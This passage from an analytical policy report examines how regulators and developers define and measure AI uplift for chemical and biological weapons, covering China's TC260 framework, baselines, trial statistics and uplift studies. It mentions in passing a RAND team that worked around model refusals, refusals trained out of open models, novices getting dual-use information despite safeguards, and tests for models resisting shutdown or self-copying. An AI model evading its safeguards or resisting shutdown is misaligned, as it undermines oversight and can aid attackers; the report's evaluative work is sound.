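The definition changed considerably between 2024 and 2025, but the best-known countermeasure hardly changed. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to select training data strictly and exclude "sensitive data" on weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The wording that Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0 is almost identical. TC260 was therefore already recommending the removal of information while it still defined the risk by capability, and the 2025 definition is closer to that recommendation.

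This remedy doesn't quite match the 2025 entry, which says that training data contains "fundamental theoretical knowledge" relevant to weapons. The remedy is to exclude "sensitive data", but an ordinary nuclear physics textbook contains fundamental theory and isn't sensitive in any usual sense. Excluding such textbooks would make models of little use to physics students, while including them would leave part of the risk TC260 describes. Filtering training data also doesn't limit what a model can look up afterwards, although the entry lists retrieval as part of the problem. Whether exclusion works even for the knowledge it covers is a separate question.

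In version 1.0, TC260 also suggested that developers and service providers reduce risks in the physical world by removing features that people might abuse and keeping each service within a preset scope. A hospital's appointments chatbot, for example, would not need to discuss toxins or write simulation software. This limit is sensible for a narrow product but harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which is meant to help with almost anything.

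They should also get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Under export controls, a manufacturer may similarly have to find out who will operate a precision machine tool, and what they will make with it, before selling it abroad. An AI company that runs its own service can check accounts and watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but it doesn't see what happens in the user's laboratory. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it may not know who the users are.

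TC260 went further in version 1.0's management measures, calling for requirements for specific users and situations, tests matched to the level of risk, and registration of systems above an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. It also wanted companies that supply models or algorithms to other countries to comply with export controls.

According to Li, TC260 again called for tighter management of end use in version 2.0, with clear requirements for using AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings. As worded, this would apply to a vaccine institute as well as to a terrorist. Li also lists "safety guardrails", filters that check what users type and what the model produces. Unlike excluding material from training data, filtering answers can catch dangerous material that a model has just retrieved.

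The double meaning of 失控 causes a problem with testing. Li reports that, under version 2.0, developers should regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The Chinese term is 技术失控, "technological loss of control", which suggests a machine that escapes human direction. A company could reasonably test for that by checking whether its model resists shutdown or copies itself, without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

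None of the measures that TC260 listed for weapons risks in version 1.0 requires developers to compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the version 2.0 measures that Sheehan and Singer and Li describe don't require it either. A developer could follow all of them and still not know how much its model would help an attacker.

The grading system doesn't measure uplift directly either. Version 2.0 has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps these three factors and says that countermeasures should match the grade. A shopping assistant with 300 million users would rank far higher on scale than a protein design tool that forty laboratories use, though the design tool could do much more to help a weapons programme. A grader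 could correct for this through the other two factors, but would need to estimate what the tool enables people to do.

Grading became more important in version 3.0, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, acknowledges that China still lacks routine professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components. The lack of guardrail testing is a serious gap for weapons risk too, because filters are the main protection against dangerous answers once a model is in use.

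### Why the wording may have changed

Any explanation of why the wording moved from capability to knowledge is interpretation. The official announcement of version 2.0, in Geopolitechs' translation, attributes the revision only to rapid progress in AI and the need to refine the risk categories.

China's tradition of content control explains why both versions exclude weapons knowledge from training data much better than it explains the new definition. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of the country's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. Regulators used to deciding what a model may say could easily come to see weapons knowledge as another kind of forbidden content, which developers should filter out of the training data and block in the answers. But the tradition was just as strong in 2024, when TC260 defined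 the same danger by capability.

Some Chinese experts would also disagree that version 2.0 is mainly about content. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, says the new material goes beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" to cover social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival.

The spread of retrieval tools explains at least one clause of the new definition, since TC260 named them in 2025 but not in 2024. If a model can search a library, a list of its training data doesn't fully describe what it knows, and "knowledge out of control" is a natural phrase for that. But chatbots could already search the web when version 1.0 came out. According to Jiang, TC260's preface to version 2.0 emphasised two other developments: reasoning models, and small, capable open-source models that made AI much easier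 to deploy. If retrieval had been the main reason for the new definition, one would also expect TC260 to include a remedy aimed at it.

The change in wording may be partly editorial. Version 2.0 adds a governing principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control (失控)", which Wang and Hong both present as one of the main changes. The drafters may have used 失控 in the weapons entry because it is the theme of the whole document, without intending a new theory of how people come to build weapons.

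Non-proliferation thinking explains more of the details than any of these. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons restrict access to knowledge, materials and equipment before anyone attempts an attack. From that point of view, it makes sense to treat the failure of "existing control systems" as a harm in itself, to name terrorists and extremists, to include missiles, and to trace end use. Missiles and end use were already in version 1.0, so this thinking predates 2025. In version 2.0, TC260 applied it to the definition, which in 2024 had largely followed the American order.

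In *高度警惕AI武器化风险*, the Hangzhou professor explicitly argues that soldiers can intercept a missile, customs officers can seize parts and the authorities can track an engineer, but nobody can easily recall a model once someone has downloaded it. The professor writes that AI spreads "the ability to make, improve and use weapons" rather than weapons themselves. On this view, the distinction between access and capability matters less, because once a model is released, people have both.

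Chinese scholars disagree about how far to take the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy") that the comparison obscures differences in the technologies and in how they affect the world. They also think it encourages people to see AI in Cold War terms, as a matter for two great powers, and to overlook everyone else. They object to using nuclear controls as a model for governing AI in general, which is compatible with wanting to keep weapons knowledge away from terrorists.

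That narrower aim has become a subject for diplomacy. The Tsinghua report by Lu and colleagues grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, where misuse of AI by non-state actors was one of the main topics. The report includes a chapter by Li Qiang on what governments can do at home and another on whether China and the United States can contain the risk together. Its introduction pairs technical ability with specialist knowledge, much as TC260 did in 2025.

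At the UN Security Council in September 2026, China's representative, Fu Cong, called for a firm response to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. According to *高度警惕AI武器化风险*, China also used the meeting to support open-source AI and oppose exclusive "small circles" that restrict the technology. These positions are hard to reconcile if the danger is losing control of knowledge, because publishing a model gives up much of the remaining control. TC260 addressed open-source models in version 2.0, warning that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, but a capable model without flaws could still teach a terrorist something useful. Sheehan and Singer call the remedy unsatisfying.

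## Uplift compared with what, and by what test?

Two laboratories could test the same model on the same task without error and still report very different uplift because they gave their comparison groups different tools. If 12% of novices (an invented figure) complete a harmful task with a new model's help, the uplift depends on which tools the other novices had.

| What the comparison group has | Success rate without the new model | Uplift in percentage points | Uplift as a ratio |
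|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own knowledge | 1% | 11 | 12 |
| A search engine | 6% | 6 | 2 |
| The best open model | 10% | 2 | 1.2 |
| The developer's previous model | 11% | 1 | 1.09 |

A journalist could accurately write that this model makes novices twelve times as likely to succeed, and the developer could accurately reply that it raises their success rate by one percentage point.

If testers compare the model with no help at all, the measured uplift includes everything a library could have provided. Real attackers always have some help, so the figure mainly shows how hard the task is. A search engine is a more realistic baseline, but search engines change. Many now show an AI-written answer above the links, and a tester who wants the older kind of search has to turn this off.

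Open models are a strong baseline because anyone, including an attacker, can download their weights. A rival's hosted model is a weaker baseline because the rival can block an account or withdraw the model, and its filters may stop an attacker. Its value as a baseline depends on how much help someone could actually get from it.

The easiest comparison is with the developer's own previous model, since the developer already has its test results. This comparison shows what has changed since the last release, but not how much AI has helped novices in total. A small change is reassuring only if the previous model was acceptable.

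### The case for counting only what a model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) judges open models by their marginal risk, measured against closed models or existing technologies such as web search. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier brief by some of the same researchers had already proposed both comparisons. The argument is that society already lives with some risk, so withholding a model that only repeats biology anyone can read on Wikipedia protects nobody and gives up any benefits it would have had.

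They set out six steps for assessing a threat:

1. Specify the attacker, the attacker's resources and the method.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Show how much risk the models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. The biosecurity study identified a threat, but did not address the existing risk, the added risk, the ease of defence or the uncertainties. They stress that an incomplete study is not enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk, but that this doesn't make it wrong.

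The method doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photoshop already existed, but the new models made it much easier for people without expertise to produce images of a particular person, and good defences were hard to find. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low.

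They also acknowledge that marginal risk alone can't settle a release decision. Their framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A baseline that rises with every release

A baseline that includes rivals' models rises whenever a rival releases a better one. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of success before any models exist, and each new model makes them 1.2 times as likely to succeed as they were with the best earlier model. A rule that blocks any model that raises the existing risk by more than 25% would allow all of them. After ten releases, the chance of success would be 6.2%. If 1,000 novices tried each year, the expected number of successes would have risen from 10 to 62, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 20% to the existing risk.

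The problem is worse if two companies release equally capable models on the same day, because each can point to the other's model and claim that its own added no uplift, even though the two together account for all of it. The rule also gives developers a reason to wait, since a model that is too dangerous to release today may become acceptable next month if a competitor releases a similar one first.

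One reply is to fix the date of the baseline, for example by comparing every model with the tools people had in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The tenth model in the example would then show a sixfold increase, even if it improved only slightly on the ninth. METR's template similarly measures new models against three from 2025.

With a fixed baseline date, testers would have to recreate the conditions of 2022, which is hard because the web has changed and many volunteers have since learned things from chatbots. A fixed date is also a poor guide to whether a developer should release a new model. An eleventh model exactly as capable as the tenth would show the same sixfold increase, even though withholding it would achieve nothing while the tenth was still available.

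Another option is to count only open models in the baseline, because nobody can withdraw them. This slows the baseline's rise but doesn't stop it. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently raises the baseline for everyone, including itself.

Defenders of the marginal approach can also point to the fifth step in Kapoor and colleagues' framework. If defences improve between releases, for example because suppliers check their customers more carefully, the chance of completing a whole attack may not rise as fast as the models improve. That reply is reasonable only if someone shows that the defences improved as fast as the models did.

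A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much uplift that release would add, while a government deciding how much risk to allow from the whole industry needs to know the total uplift from all releases. Publishing two figures, one measured against the alternatives available today and one against those available on a fixed date, would serve both.

### What the three documents compare with

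The evidence that NIST cites in the Profile uses a search engine as the baseline, but the definition of the risk refers to "eased access" without specifying a baseline.

NIST does choose a baseline in its footnote on bias, which gives examples of a person left worse off than they would have been "in the absence of any AI system". If the same baseline were applied to weapons, a rival developer's release of a model could not raise it. The baseline in the first draft of AI 800-1 does rise with such releases, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute counted other AI models among the attacker's alternatives.

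The Code has no general baseline for CBRN risk, but Appendix 2 allows comparisons with a "safe reference model". According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, a model can have this status for a particular risk if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office;
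- the signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it raises no materially different scenario for harm, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The signatory can then skip the independent outside evaluation and needn't publish a summary of its report on the model, but it still has to analyse the CBRN risk itself.

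The baseline can rise because of an exception that lets signatories disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. Suppose a reference model scores 50% on a biology benchmark and its successor scores 52%. Once the successor has completed the full assessment, it can become the reference for a model that scores 54%. After five such steps the score is 60%, and nobody has had to compare the last model with the first.

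The Code limits this drift because each new reference model must also be acceptable under the signatory's own risk tiers. If the tiers do not change, a series of small increases will eventually cross one.

The Code's treatment of older models is less clear. Claude Opus 4 was on the market before July 2025, so it meets the first condition without an assessment under the Code, and Anthropic knows enough about its own model. But Anthropic had already decided, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 might have reached a dangerous level of biological capability. One could argue that this is a "reasonable ground" for denying it reference status, or that the safeguards Anthropic added are a sufficient answer.

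Commitment 6 of the Code uses open models as the baseline more directly. Under this commitment, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of one anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would have little reason to steal it. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model could be worse than an open model at most things but better at virology.

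The legal definition of systemic risk also changes over time because it depends on what the most advanced models can do. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to keep it limited to the most advanced models as more models passed the computing threshold. A model that qualified in 2025 could therefore stop qualifying a few years later even if it was no safer.

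China's TC260 names no baseline in its 2024 or 2025 wording on weapons. The closest it comes to one is the phrase "existing control regimes" in the 2025 entry, in China Daily's translation. The phrase suggests a comparison with a world in which governments still control the knowledge, but a tester could hardly reproduce that world in an experiment.

TC260 grades risk in version 3.0 by three factors, none of which depends on what else is available. A model would presumably get the same grade whether it was the first of its kind or the fiftieth. This avoids the problem of a rising baseline, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the fiftieth model adds nothing to what is already available.

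### Public information under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains the clearest legal statement of the marginal view. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk that a model will give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

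The law then excludes risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Reciting a hazardous page from a widely available textbook would therefore not make a model a catastrophic risk under the law.

The last few words of the exclusion matter most for the rising baseline, because they prevent a developer from excusing its model on the ground that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The developer can still point to a textbook or a website. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly omits this limit and describes the exclusion as covering information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source", wording that could include a rival's chatbot.

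The phrase "substantially similar form" is open to dispute. If a model gathers facts from forty papers into one clear plan, each fact is public but the plan may not be. An answer that diagnoses one user's failed experiment probably has no public equivalent. The exclusion therefore removes much of what an access test would count but keeps most of the help that uplift studies are designed to measure. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's answer that somebody has posted on a website, since the source is then public but arguably still a foundation model.

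However, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to measure uplift. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the assistance, and a trained chemist might gain very little from assistance that would greatly improve a beginner's chances.

### Five kinds of test

Developers mainly use five kinds of test, and only one of them measures uplift directly.

| Test | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Access: what the model knows | Little, once experts have written the questions |
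| Refusal tests | Access: what the model will tell an ordinary user | Little |
| Expert red-teaming | Access: the best help a skilled person can extract | Days or weeks of scarce experts' time |
| Agent tasks | What the model can do by itself | Engineering work and computing time |
| Randomised trials | Uplift for the people and task in the trial | Months of work, many volunteers and sometimes a laboratory |

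Developers can easily repeat knowledge questions for every version of a model. The questions do not include a baseline, but a tester can add one by giving the same questions to people with a search engine and keeping only those that the people fail. The remaining questions measure access to information beyond what people found with the search engine, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody has used the answers for anything. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned in its 2024 draft that easy-to-run benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests don't confirm.

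A refusal test measures the safeguards more than the model. It has little value for an open model, since a user can train the refusals away. Even if a hosted model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. An attacker who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, treats red-teaming as a minimum expectation for developers. Experts who do red-teaming can judge whether an answer leaves out a vital step. But an expert who concludes that an answer "would help a novice" is predicting uplift, and may have forgotten what it is like to be a novice.

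The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists further difficulties with imitating attackers. Developers may lack the right specialists, some relevant information is closely guarded, and a real attacker may be willing to spend far more time than a tester. Making a weapon to check the model's advice would be dangerous and unethical.

In an agent task, the model works alone with tools such as a web browser or biology software. The result approximates uplift when a user could delegate the whole job. If an agent completes 60% of a set of computer-based design tasks and an unaided novice completes 5%, delegating the tasks would raise the novice's completion rate by up to 55 percentage points at the design stage. The gain would be smaller if the novice couldn't describe the tasks properly or recognise a wrong result. The test usually covers only work done on a computer, so it gives little information about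 practical work unless the agent can also control laboratory equipment.

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with the model or without it. With enough people, the two groups should be similar in skill and persistence, so the difference in their success rates estimates p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>. The trial's designers set the baseline by choosing which tools the comparison group can use. If volunteers in that group secretly use a chatbot, the trial will underestimate the uplift.

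Such a trial still measures uplift only on a substitute task, for volunteers who mean no harm and usually have limited time. It also takes so long that the developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready.

### Why a trial needs hundreds of people

Suppose a model doubles novices' chance of success from 5% to 10%. The size of the trial needed to detect this depends on two conventions. A 5% significance level means that if the model makes no difference, the trial will wrongly find one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the model does have this effect, the trial will detect it 80% of the time.

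A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))]² ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two success rates, 0.075, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen significance level and power. The term in square brackets is about 1.042, and its square is about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 435 people per group, or 870 altogether. If each person spent one week at a laboratory bench, the trial would use nearly 17 years of bench time.

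The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a model that raised success from 5% to 30% would take about 36 people per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 per group, because successes are so rare that random variation can easily obscure the difference.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by scoring each step of a task or by choosing a task that more people can finish, because both give the trial more successes to compare. But the result then applies only to those steps or that easier task, and someone has to argue that it carries over to the whole chain.

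### When a small trial finds nothing

Suppose the same researcher can afford only 20 people per group. On average, one person will succeed without the model and two with it. Even though the model doubles the chance of success, there is a 39% chance that the group using it will do no better than the group without it.

If one person in the comparison group succeeds, at least seven in the AI group must succeed for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. This trial could therefore probably detect a model that turned most novices into competent technicians. A null result would be fair evidence against an effect that large, but almost no evidence against a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%.

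If nobody in the AI group succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the true success rate is low. In a group of 20 people, a true success rate of 14% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

Small trials can also exaggerate uplift. With 20 people per group, the smallest statistically significant difference is 25 percentage points (no successes in one group and five in the other). If the true effect is 5 points, any significant increase a trial finds will be at least five times too large.

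The range of effects that fit the data is more informative than "no significant difference". If 2 out of 40 people succeed without the model and 4 out of 40 with it, the 95% confidence interval runs very roughly from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 16. A developer that reported only "no significant uplift" would be leaving out the possible 16-point rise. With 435 people per group and 5% succeeding in both, the interval would shrink to about 3 points either way, but a 3-point rise would still be a large increase on a baseline of 5%.

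The Code gives the AI Office some grounds to ask about this, because its glossary lists statistical power as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. But power is only an example there, and the Code sets no minimum for it.

A developer could also reverse the burden of proof, as medical researchers do when they test whether a new treatment is no worse than an old one. The researcher assumes that the model gives at least 5 percentage points of uplift, rather than none, and clears it only if the data rule out an uplift that large. With a 5% success rate in both groups, the usual formula gives about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model. A trial that is too small then fails to clear the model, whereas the ordinary design would have made the model seem safe.

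The choice of baseline also affects how large the trial must be. In the example at the start of this section, detecting the new model's effect with 80% power would take about 80 people per group if the comparison group had no help, about 360 if it had a search engine, about 3,800 if it had the best open model, and about 16,000 if it had the developer's previous model. A developer that compares each new model with the last one, in trials of a few dozen people, will almost always find no significant uplift, even if novices' chances of success are rising every year.

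## What have experiments found about AI help with dangerous biology and chemistry?

Early in 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Neither found a significant gain, and NIST relied on both when it wrote in the Profile that chatbots gave minimal help beyond a search engine. The participants wrote plans and answers but did no laboratory work.

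In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play attackers. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person, and experts then scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet-only teams, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower.

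RAND concluded that the language models of the day "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, but its study could only have detected a large change. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of teams at 15 and thought the limitations too serious for the findings to be conclusive. With so few teams, one unusually good one can shift an average. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was on each team, in a passage quoted in the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The highest score went to a team that concentrated on getting round a model's refusals, which is weak evidence, from one team, that skill with the model may matter more than access to it.

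In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course answered five written questions, each about one stage of an attack, from the idea to the release. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used it. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with about 25 people in each arm, only a very large difference would have been.

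GPT-4 seems to have helped experts more than students, but that may be because OpenAI gave the experts a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students' version sometimes did. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 still did as well as experts without it. GPT-4 didn't save either group any time.

OpenAI said that it was testing access to information, and that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. The study had the comparison group needed to estimate uplift, but it measured only the quality of participants' written answers. OpenAI noticed from participants' searches that detailed papers, even on quite dangerous agents, were easier to find online than it had expected. That may have left GPT-4 little room to help.

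### Why Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025

Anthropic later treated uncertainty about uplift as a reason for caution. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute's comparison of seven developers lists no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

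Results from groups that small are weak evidence by themselves, and Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model concluded that the company could not rule out the degree of uplift that calls for "ASL-3", a stricter set of safeguards, so it applied them. OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological capability because it saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Neither decision means the company had measured a large uplift.

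### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with all AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

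The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

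The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

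Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The results for separate tasks are more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. This second result deserves a little less weight because leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less alike. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across all the tasks, and the share of people who reached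 each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

They also combined the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they decided on after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same gain applied independently to each of the three core tasks, AI would make a novice nearly three times as likely to complete the whole sequence. But the model's estimate for the full sequence was only 1.32, so the gains didn't obviously compound.

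AI helped participants keep cells alive, which seems to depend on tacit knowledge, but not assemble DNA, which depends on information. People usually learn to keep cells alive from a mentor because it takes a practised eye and careful hands. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the chatbots' step-by-step instructions seem to have helped the AI group. To assemble DNA, participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose matching materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often got these steps wrong.

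Models from mid-2025 were prone to that kind of mistake, but newer ones may not be. Hong and colleagues point to later systems that specialise in biology and make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had devised changes that made a DNA assembly procedure 79 times as efficient. OpenAI did not test whether a beginner could follow the procedure, but it did measure the gain in the laboratory.

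The trial probably overestimates how close the successful novices were to being able to make a virus on their own. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated each task separately, so participants didn't have to buy anything, set up equipment or join the stages together. On the other hand, participants could use AI only during sessions, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

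### Thirteen hours at a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much more worrying result. Novices in their study worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related biology problems, entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

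Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62, just below the lower limit here. The intervals aren't strictly comparable, because one study counted completed tasks and the other scored answers. Still, the gap is wide enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so a novice would often have done better by handing in the model's answer than by trying to improve it or using only part of it. Trials of people using AI can therefore underestimate what a novice who learns to delegate could achieve, at least for work that a model can finish on a computer.

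Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Under a strict access standard, this would count as a failure regardless of what the novices did with the information.

### Models that outscore virologists

Developers rely heavily on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists and a score of 58% for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% in outside testing by SecureBio, excluding questions the model refused to answer. That was the highest score SecureBio had seen.

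Models have also outscored experts at troubleshooting laboratory methods that aren't available online. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures they had used themselves and invent realistic mistakes for the model to diagnose. The test has 156 questions based on 52 procedures. Twelve other PhD scientists took it, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals.

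These tests cover more practical know-how than a list of dangerous facts would, but they involve no novice and no laboratory. The question writer has already noticed the relevant symptoms and described them in technical language, which a novice may be unable to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

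The study by Hong and colleagues is the clearest case of high knowledge scores without matching practical success. They chose their models partly for their scores on this same virology test, and the leading models were already beating experts on tests of this kind. Yet novices who used the models for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the core tasks.

The scores are also becoming less useful for telling models apart. On the virology test, Claude Mythos 5 (the June version) scored 59%, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same. OpenAI thinks its troubleshooting test may be near its ceiling and is considering dropping it. The models may have stopped improving at this kind of question, but it seems at least as likely that the questions they still get wrong are ambiguous or depend on details that experts would disagree about.

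### What the newest system cards report

In its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. CB-1 is close to the barriers clause in the EU's Code, while CB-2 also includes much of what the impact clause covers.

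Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident about this. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2. The same card covers Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards for general use. Most of the human testing used an earlier version without safeguards, so the findings describe what the model can do rather than what the public would get from it.

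Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its "uplift" from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model helps no more than a textbook or simple web search, a 3 means it helps as much as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights that only a few people in the world could. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

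The scale's wording uses the internet as a baseline, but there was no comparison group, so the ratings are experts' estimates of uplift rather than measurements.

Anthropic also tried to test whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. It paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the strongest generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

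With five teams, the exercise is closer to a demonstration than a measurement. It is still relevant to how much a model helps trained people, which trials of novices can't show. The generalists were already scientists, and the model seems to have made up for much of what they didn't know about plants. Specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems, including one the model had missed.

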